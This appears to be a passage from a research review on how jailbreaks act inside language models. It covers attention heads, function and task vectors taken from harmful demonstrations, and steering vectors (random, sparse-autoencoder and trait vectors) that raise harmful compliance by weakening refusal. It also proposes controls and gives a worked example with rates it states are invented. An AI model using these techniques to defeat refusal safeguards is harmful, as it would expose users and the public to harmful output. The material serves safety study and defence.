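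A few studies have altered attention heads and measured both safety and ordinary performance. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) removed the heads whose outputs changed most under a jailbreak. Harmful compliance fell, while behaviour on benign instructions stayed close to normal. Weakening the heads instead of removing them had small, inconsistent effects. The removal result suggests that some heads matter more for jailbreaks than for following ordinary instructions, but it doesn't show whether the model could still learn from examples.

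Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, switched off each attention head in turn in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each head's conflict between safety and general ability by combining the resulting changes in refusals and MMLU accuracy with a measure of how far safety training and general training pull the head in opposite directions. When they trained the quarter of heads with the most conflict for safety, Qwen2.5 7B's average score on general benchmarks fell from 76.9 to 54.8. Training the quarter with the least conflict lowered it only to 73.3 and improved safety slightly more.

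The gap was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the two choices left general performance at 56.0 and 61.3, and a random quarter gave 57.8. Still, some heads are clearly safer to change than others. The same head-by-head map could show whether FV heads matter for refusal if it used few-shot accuracy instead of MMLU and kept the direction of each change. Cai and colleagues recorded only the size of each change, so a head that supports refusal and one that opposes it could receive the same score.

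Some attention heads are involved in both safety and other abilities. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found a notable overlap between the heads involved in refusal and those involved in hallucination, and intervening on 20 of the shared heads made attacks succeed more often. Refusal may therefore not have its own separate circuit.

### The comparison that is missing

To test the overlap directly, an experimenter would choose FV heads using benign tasks, remove them, and measure both benign few-shot learning and the effect of harmful demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is again the natural model to start with. She should test demonstration heads and instruction heads separately, and in one round of tests leave intact the heads that rank highly in both sets. Removing single heads would probably reveal little, since *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found no single head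 that was necessary for refusal in a small Qwen model.

The useful quantity is how much of the examples' effect disappears. Let $R_n$ be a rate with $n$ examples and $R_0$ the same rate without examples, and let a minus sign mark the rates after removing the heads. The share of the effect lost is

$$L = 1 - \frac{R_n^{-} - R_0^{-}}{R_n - R_0}$$

For benign tasks, $R$ is accuracy, and for jailbreaks it is harmful compliance. Suppose harmful demonstrations raise compliance from 5% to 65%. If they raise it only from 5% to 20% after the removal, $L$ is 75%. But if the removal breaks refusal, so that clean prompts produce 65% compliance, $L$ could reach 100% even though the model has become less safe. The study would therefore have to report the four rates as well as $L$.

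| Benign few-shot learning | Effect of harmful demonstrations | Likely explanation | Consequence for a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Both depend on the FV heads | Suppressing these heads costs in-context learning |
| Falls | Stays | Compliance depends on other components | Suppressing FV heads does harm and gives no protection |
| Stays | Falls | The jailbreak needs these heads more than benign tasks do | A defence could target them at little cost |
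| Stays | Stays | Other heads compensate, or the selection missed the important ones | The test gives no basis for a defence |

A drop in both benign task performance and harmful compliance after removing these heads would support the task account only if removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did much less damage. Otherwise, the model may have become worse at using long prompts. If the overlap is real, filtering the prompt would be a better defence than suppressing the shared heads.

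If only benign learning falls, the task account is probably wrong for demonstration FV heads in that model. The instruction heads would be the next to test. If removing them stopped the jailbreak, a defence that targeted them might preserve learning from examples but make the model worse at following instructions. Deng and colleagues found possible evidence of this tradeoff. Strengthening safety heads while countering continuation heads cut attack success in Qwen from 68% to 7% on one set of requests, but its instruction-following score fell from 72.5 to 61.6. Applying the method to random heads also lowered the score, to 65.1, so much of the drop came from the method itself. Training a copy of the model to imitate the protected one restored the score to 71.9, with attack success at 5%.

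If removing the heads weakens only the jailbreak, the heads may still not be specific to harmful compliance. A model close to refusing may need to lose only a little of the task signal to refuse again, while an antonym task can tolerate the same loss. Removing the heads a few at a time would show whether the jailbreak fails before benign learning does. If it does, a mild intervention could stop the jailbreak and preserve benign learning, even though both use the same heads.

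If removing the function vector (FV) heads lowers neither benign-task accuracy nor harmful compliance, the test is probably at fault, because removing FV heads sharply reduced few-shot accuracy in earlier work. Heads that work against the task could hide an effect, as Wang found on rule-following tasks. The result can also depend on how the heads are removed: in Wang's experiments, setting the supporting heads' outputs to zero lowered accuracy on both tasks, but replacing the outputs with their averages raised it on one of them. The experimenter should therefore try both methods before concluding that the heads don't matter.

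## What a rise in compliance after patching does and does not show

Suppose an experimenter extracts a vector from harmful demonstrations, inserts it while a chat model reads clean prompts, and finds that the model now answers many requests it used to refuse. This result does not by itself show that the vector carries the comply task, because refusal is easy to disturb and vectors unrelated to demonstrations or harm can produce the same kind of rise.

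### Random directions and harmless concepts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added vectors with random directions to the activations of several open chat models. Without an added vector, the models refused all 100 harmful test requests. With one, they complied 1% to 13% of the time, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and all 100 requests, the compliance rate was 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

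Incoherent output does not explain the rise in compliance. The automatic judge counted incoherent replies as safe, and Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1% at the strength used in this test. People checked 100 of the replies the judge had marked as harmful and agreed with it on 94.

Random vectors also vary widely around the average. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors each led to answers to at least five of the 100 requests. An experimenter who compares her vector with a single random one could easily pick an unusually weak control, so she needs many random vectors with the same norm as her own. If she tries several layers and strengths and keeps the best result, she should do the same for the random vectors. She also can't use the rates from this study as her baseline, because Korznikov and colleagues steered at nearly every token of the prompt and the reply. A function vector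 is usually added at one token, where a random vector may have much less effect.

Vectors with a recognisable meaning raised compliance about as much as random ones. Korznikov and colleagues took 1,000 of them from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. Average compliance in Llama was again 4.6%, and 817 of the vectors made the model answer at least one request. The labels of the most effective vectors included "brand identity" and a description of verbs that express possibility. The best of the 1,000 worked on 35 of the 100 requests. Its label may not cover everything it does, but if a vector taken from harmful demonstrations had reached 35%, the result would look like strong evidence for a comply task.

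A vector that worked on one category of harm usually did not work much better than average on the others. This pattern could help distinguish a comply vector from an accidental one. If harmful demonstrations teach a general task, vectors from different sets of demonstrations should make the model answer largely the same requests, across many topics.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar side effect for vectors that a developer might want to use. Vectors learned from harmless data to make a model more compliant, or to make it write in JSON, substantially increased the success of jailbreaks. A vector from harmless demonstrations could therefore also raise harmful compliance.

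It is less clear why a random vector weakens refusal. Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful autoencoder vectors with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the vectors had almost no overlap with the refusal direction that could explain the effect. The researchers think the vectors interfere with the computation that produces refusal.

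A simpler effect may contribute. Before each component reads the hidden state $h$, the model rescales it to a standard length. Suppose an added vector $v$ is at right angles to both $h$ and the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. The refusal signal relative to the length of the hidden state is then

$$\frac{(h+v)\cdot\hat{r}}{\|h+v\|} = \frac{h\cdot\hat{r}}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+\|v\|^2}}$$

If $v$ is as long as $h$, the signal falls to 71% of its former size, even though $v$ does not point against refusal. This can't be the whole explanation, because then every random vector of the same length would have about the same effect.

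### Overlap with the refusal direction

Other vectors do point against refusal, though nobody designed them to. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness by contrasting answers that showed the trait with answers that didn't. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering towards "self-awareness" raised harmful compliance from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak text.

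That case is extreme. Without an attack in the prompt, steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple attack templates, the changes were larger, ranging from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57.

Attacks succeeded more often with trait vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and less often with those that pointed along it. Under one of the attacks, a vector's alignment with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest model. The published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the same pattern in five models is hard to attribute to chance. Steering towards self-awareness also made the Qwen models refuse fewer harmless requests, as expected if the vector weakens refusal in general.

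A harmful-demonstration vector could work in the same way, and removing its refusal component may not settle whether it does. When Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the refusal component from their trait vectors, the average effect on attack success shrank by only about 15–25% in the models above 3 billion parameters. They suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed component. A vector can therefore keep most of its effect after the removal and still work by weakening refusal.

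The strong link with refusal in this audit and the near-zero overlap that Korznikov and colleagues found could both be right, although the results seem to conflict. The autoencoder vectors in their study hardly overlapped with refusal, so overlap could not explain why some worked better than others, whereas the trait vectors varied a lot in how much they overlapped with it. A vector can probably raise compliance either by pushing against refusal or by disturbing the computation that produces it.

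Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better direction to remove from a trait vector. Removing it was meant to restore refusal of harmful requests, keep the vector's intended effect, and not cause refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average attack success rate over three traits and seven kinds of prompt, including plain harmful requests.

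| Model | No steering | Trait vector | Trait vector without refusal direction | Trait vector without learned direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The cleaned vectors kept an average of 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model. So the part of a self-awareness vector that harms safety is largely separate from the part that makes the model talk about itself. A rise in compliance is therefore weak evidence about what a vector mainly encodes.

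The same search would not work for testing whether harmful demonstrations teach a comply task. A comply vector's intended effect is to make the model answer harmful requests, so a search for whatever causes harmful compliance would remove the comply task along with everything else. A self-awareness vector avoids this problem because its intended effect is separate from the damage to refusal. The control for a comply vector has to use refusal directions found independently of that vector.

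Li and Kasneci found that steering Llama-3.1-8B either towards or away from the traits made several attacks more successful. If a harmful-demonstration vector raised compliance both when added and when subtracted, it would more likely be disturbing refusal than carrying a task.

Side effects also complicate the persona account, because a model that gives worse moral answers after an intervention has not necessarily adopted a worse character. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for such effects, steering a model to stop refusing often impaired its commonsense moral judgement, by up to 26%.

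### When the method fails on harmless tasks

No rise in compliance would also be hard to interpret, because function vectors and task vectors often fail on tasks that models plainly learn from examples. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. For function vectors and task vectors, they used 11 harmless tasks, such as antonyms, capital cities and translation. They counted how often a vector recovered a given share of the accuracy the same model reached with five examples in the prompt.

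| Method | Recovers at least half | Recovers at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Each percentage is a share of all combinations of model and task. Recovering 90% is a demanding standard, but even with the best settings, function vectors reached less than half the five-shot accuracy in about a quarter of cases. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind these methods are flawed. A milder reading is that the methods work well in some models and badly in others, for reasons nobody has yet identified. Either way, we can learn little from a failed attempt to transfer the comply task unless a benign function vector works in the same model.

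Some of the failures cast doubt on the assumption that a few heads carry the task. In one Mistral model, the vector for capital cities had no clear effect until it included about 10% of all heads, and it kept improving up to 50%. With that many heads, a function vector is hardly more specific than the hidden state, and a vector taken from harmful demonstrations would probably include heads that promote or suppress refusal. Chat models also tended to need more heads than base models. On average, function vectors worked better in chat models than in base models, while task vectors worked worse, so the two methods could lead to different conclusions about the same jailbreak.

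The best settings came from a search over eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer. In a model with 32 layers that makes 2,048 combinations, and each test had only 50 questions, so a setting could score well by chance. That risk is much larger for compliance than for antonyms, where a model is unlikely to produce the right word by accident. Some random vectors also raise the compliance rate, and picking the best of 2,048 attempts will make almost any vector look more effective than it is. The experimenter should choose the settings on one set of harmful requests and report the result on another.

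A researcher also has to look at the right token. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) copied hidden states from different points in prompts with examples and tested whether each state could make the model do the task without the examples. In three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, this worked well at the colon just before the answer and mostly failed at the other punctuation and formatting tokens. Yet a simple classifier could identify the task from hidden states throughout the prompt.

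So a model can hold information about a task in a form that doesn't drive its behaviour. A classifier that recognised harmful demonstrations from the hidden state would not show that the comply task was active there. A transfer test at the wrong token could also miss an existing comply task. In a chat model, several fixed markers separate the user's request from the reply, and it isn't obvious which of them corresponds to the colon. The experimenter could find out by putting benign demonstrations in the same chat format.

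More examples gave better task vectors on 12 of the 14 simple tasks. On the other two, which required counting the colours or fruits in a short list, the model clearly learned from the examples, but vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples produced. Compliance seems simpler than counting, but a many-shot jailbreak could still depend on information that the model never gathers at one token. The vectors also tended to get shorter with more examples in Gemma and longer in some Qwen3 models, so comparisons between short and long jailbreaks should report results at the vectors' natural lengths as well as at equal length.

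A vector may also raise accuracy while encoding the wrong task. Suppose an experimenter extracts three vectors, meant to move a month forward by one, two and three places, but all three encode "name the next month". Average accuracy across the three tasks would rise from near zero to 33%, and repeating the extraction with new examples would give the same vectors. These checks would show that the vectors are stable and have a causal effect, but not that each one encodes its intended task. Using only a few distinct months in the examples would make this error more likely, because the examples would fit more than one rule.

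The comply task also resembles other tasks, such as "continue in this format" or "write a long, detailed reply". To rule them out, the experimenter needs prompts on which the candidate tasks call for different replies, such as a request to translate a dangerous question into French. A model following a general task of doing what the user asks would translate the question. If it answered the question instead, the vector would encode something narrower, and if it produced an imaginary dialogue, the vector would mostly encode the format.

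### What to compare harmful demonstrations with

The standard function-vector procedure uses shuffled answers, which have no obvious equivalent for harmful demonstrations. Each available substitute preserves or removes something different.

| Comparison prompt | What it shares with harmful demonstrations | What the contrast isolates |
|---|---|---|
| The same harmful questions, refused | Subject matter and dialogue format | Answering instead of refusing, mixed with whatever the refusals teach |
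| Harmless questions, answered | Helpful answers and dialogue format | Harmful subject matter, mixed with willingness to answer it |
| Harmful questions with one another's answers | Almost everything, including compliance | The match between each question and its answer |

Using mismatched answers follows the original procedure most closely but is the least useful option. Mismatched answers still demonstrate compliance, so there may be little left to restore by patching a head's output into that run, and heads that carry the comply task could score close to zero.

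Refused questions give a clear difference in behaviour, but a model shown a long run of refusals also learns from those examples to refuse. A vector made by subtracting that run may work only because it removes the examples' effect. Refusals also tend to be shorter than answers, so some of the difference will reflect length.

Comparing with answered harmless questions leaves the harmful subject matter in the vector, even if the experimenter uses Dai and Patel's harmless rewrites to reduce the mismatch in wording. This could make the patched model less likely to comply, since harmful subject matter normally makes a model more likely to refuse.

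Combining comparisons does better than any one of them. As a simplification, suppose the average output of the heads is a sum of parts: $F$ for the format, $H$ for harmful subject matter, $A$ for answering, $R$ for refusing, and $C$ for whatever is specific to answering a request despite its harm. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{harmful answered} - \text{harmful refused} &= (F+H+A+C)-(F+H+R) = A+C-R \\
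\text{harmless answered} - \text{harmless refused} &= (F+A)-(F+R) = A-R
\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves $C$, the narrow comply task. This requires a fourth set of demonstrations, in which the assistant refuses harmless questions. Because such refusals are strange, the model might treat them differently from ordinary ones, in which case $R$ would not cancel exactly. The vectors also may not be simple sums of these parts. Still, a vector that raised compliance after this double subtraction would be much better evidence for a comply task than one from harmful demonstrations alone.

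### How a reply opens and what it contains

The usual score has a similar problem, because a compliant reply has no single correct first word. The nearest substitute is the probability that the reply opens like a refusal. *Steering Externalities* reports that harmless vectors lower this probability over the first few tokens.

The opening of a response can mislead readers about whether the model complies. Dai and Patel found that Llama often began with cheerful agreement and then refused. Korznikov and colleagues describe the reverse in a steered Llama, which refused to write something and then wrote it.

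Suppose that 30 of 100 replies to harmful requests open agreeably but 10 of those then refuse, while 8 of the other 70 comply. Scoring the replies by their openings gives 30% compliance, close to the true rate of 28%. If adding a vector changes only the manner of the replies, 50 might open agreeably, with 30 of those then refusing and 8 of the other 50 complying. The score would rise to 50%, but the true rate of harmful compliance would still be 28%.

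Reading complete replies avoids this error but takes far more work, because the procedure tests every head on many prompts. A reasonable compromise is to choose heads with a score that is quick to compute, then test the finished vector on complete replies. Similarly, Li and Kasneci used the probability of refusal words in the first four tokens to search for their direction, then had an automatic judge assess full replies.

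Another reason full replies matter is that a comply vector inserted at one token might start an answer that later turns into a refusal. Li, Campbell and colleagues found that a task vector could guide a longer output, but that its influence faded when the output had several independent parts.

The measured compliance rate also depends on the judge's rules. Korznikov and colleagues ignored disclaimers and counted agreement without harmful content as safe, whereas Dai and Patel counted anything other than a refusal as compliance, however vague. A vector that makes replies evasive would look effective under Dai and Patel's rule and nearly useless under Korznikov and colleagues' rule.

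### A worked example with invented rates

Suppose an experimenter has a sound contrast, judges complete replies and tests 100 clean requests. She adds each vector at its natural length, except the random vector, which she scales to the length of the harmful-demonstration vector. The rates below are invented.

| Vector added | Harmful compliance | Rise over no vector | Rise beyond random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
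| None | 4% | | |
| Random, equal size | 10% | 6 points | |
| From benign demonstrations | 12% | 8 points | 2 points |
| From harmful demonstrations | 40% | 36 points | 30 points |
| From harmful demonstrations, without refusal component | 13% | 9 points | 3 points |

Patching raises compliance from 4% to 40%, but a random disturbance accounts for 6 of those 36 points. The benign vector raises compliance by only 2 points more than the random disturbance does, so a long dialogue with a helpful assistant does not explain the rest. This counts against the idea that the patched vector encodes a general task of complying, since benign demonstrations should teach that task too.

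The last row decides between the narrower explanations. Of the 30 points beyond the random vector, the share that survives without the refusal component is

$$\frac{13-10}{40-10} = 10\%$$

With 100 requests, a gap between 10% and 13% is well within sampling error, so the remaining effect may be zero. These rates support the refusal account, in which the vector produced by the demonstrations makes the model comply almost entirely by counteracting refusal. If the vector also carries a task or a persona, that part has little effect on whether the model answers. The rates can't rule out a persona that shows only in the tone of the model's replies.

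Before accepting this verdict, the experimenter should check that the shortened vector isn't just too weak. If the original has a cosine similarity of −0.6 with the refusal direction, removing its component along that direction leaves a vector 80% as long, because $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$. She could scale the remainder back to full length. She could also add the refusal component alone, which should produce close to 40% compliance if the refusal account is right.

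A task vector needs somewhat different controls, because it overwrites the hidden state instead of adding to it. Replacing the whole state with random numbers would probably produce nonsense, so a hidden state from an unrelated prompt makes a better baseline. Removing the refusal component altogether would also be wrong, since it would delete the model's own refusal signal. The experimenter should restore that signal to its level on the clean prompt. With $\theta$ for the task vector and $h$ for the hidden state it replaces, the corrected vector is

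$$\theta' = \theta - (\theta\cdot\hat{r})\,\hat{r} + (h\cdot\hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

If the last rate in the table were 36% instead of 13%, with the others unchanged, the surviving share would be 26 of 30 points, or 87%. Weakened refusal along the known direction could then no longer explain most of the effect, and neither could random disturbance or ordinary helpfulness. The narrow comply task and a persona willing to answer would become serious candidates.

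The comply-task explanation would not yet be established. Removing the refusal component cut the rise in compliance over the unsteered model by only 11%, from 36 points to 32. But the trait vectors of Li, Fastowski and colleagues typically lost only 15–25% of their effect under the same treatment, and they include a self-awareness vector, which clearly does not carry a comply task. The experimenter would have to remove a wider set of independently identified refusal directions and see whether compliance stayed near 36%. If it did, the model's answers to harmless questions could help distinguish a comply task from a malevolent persona.
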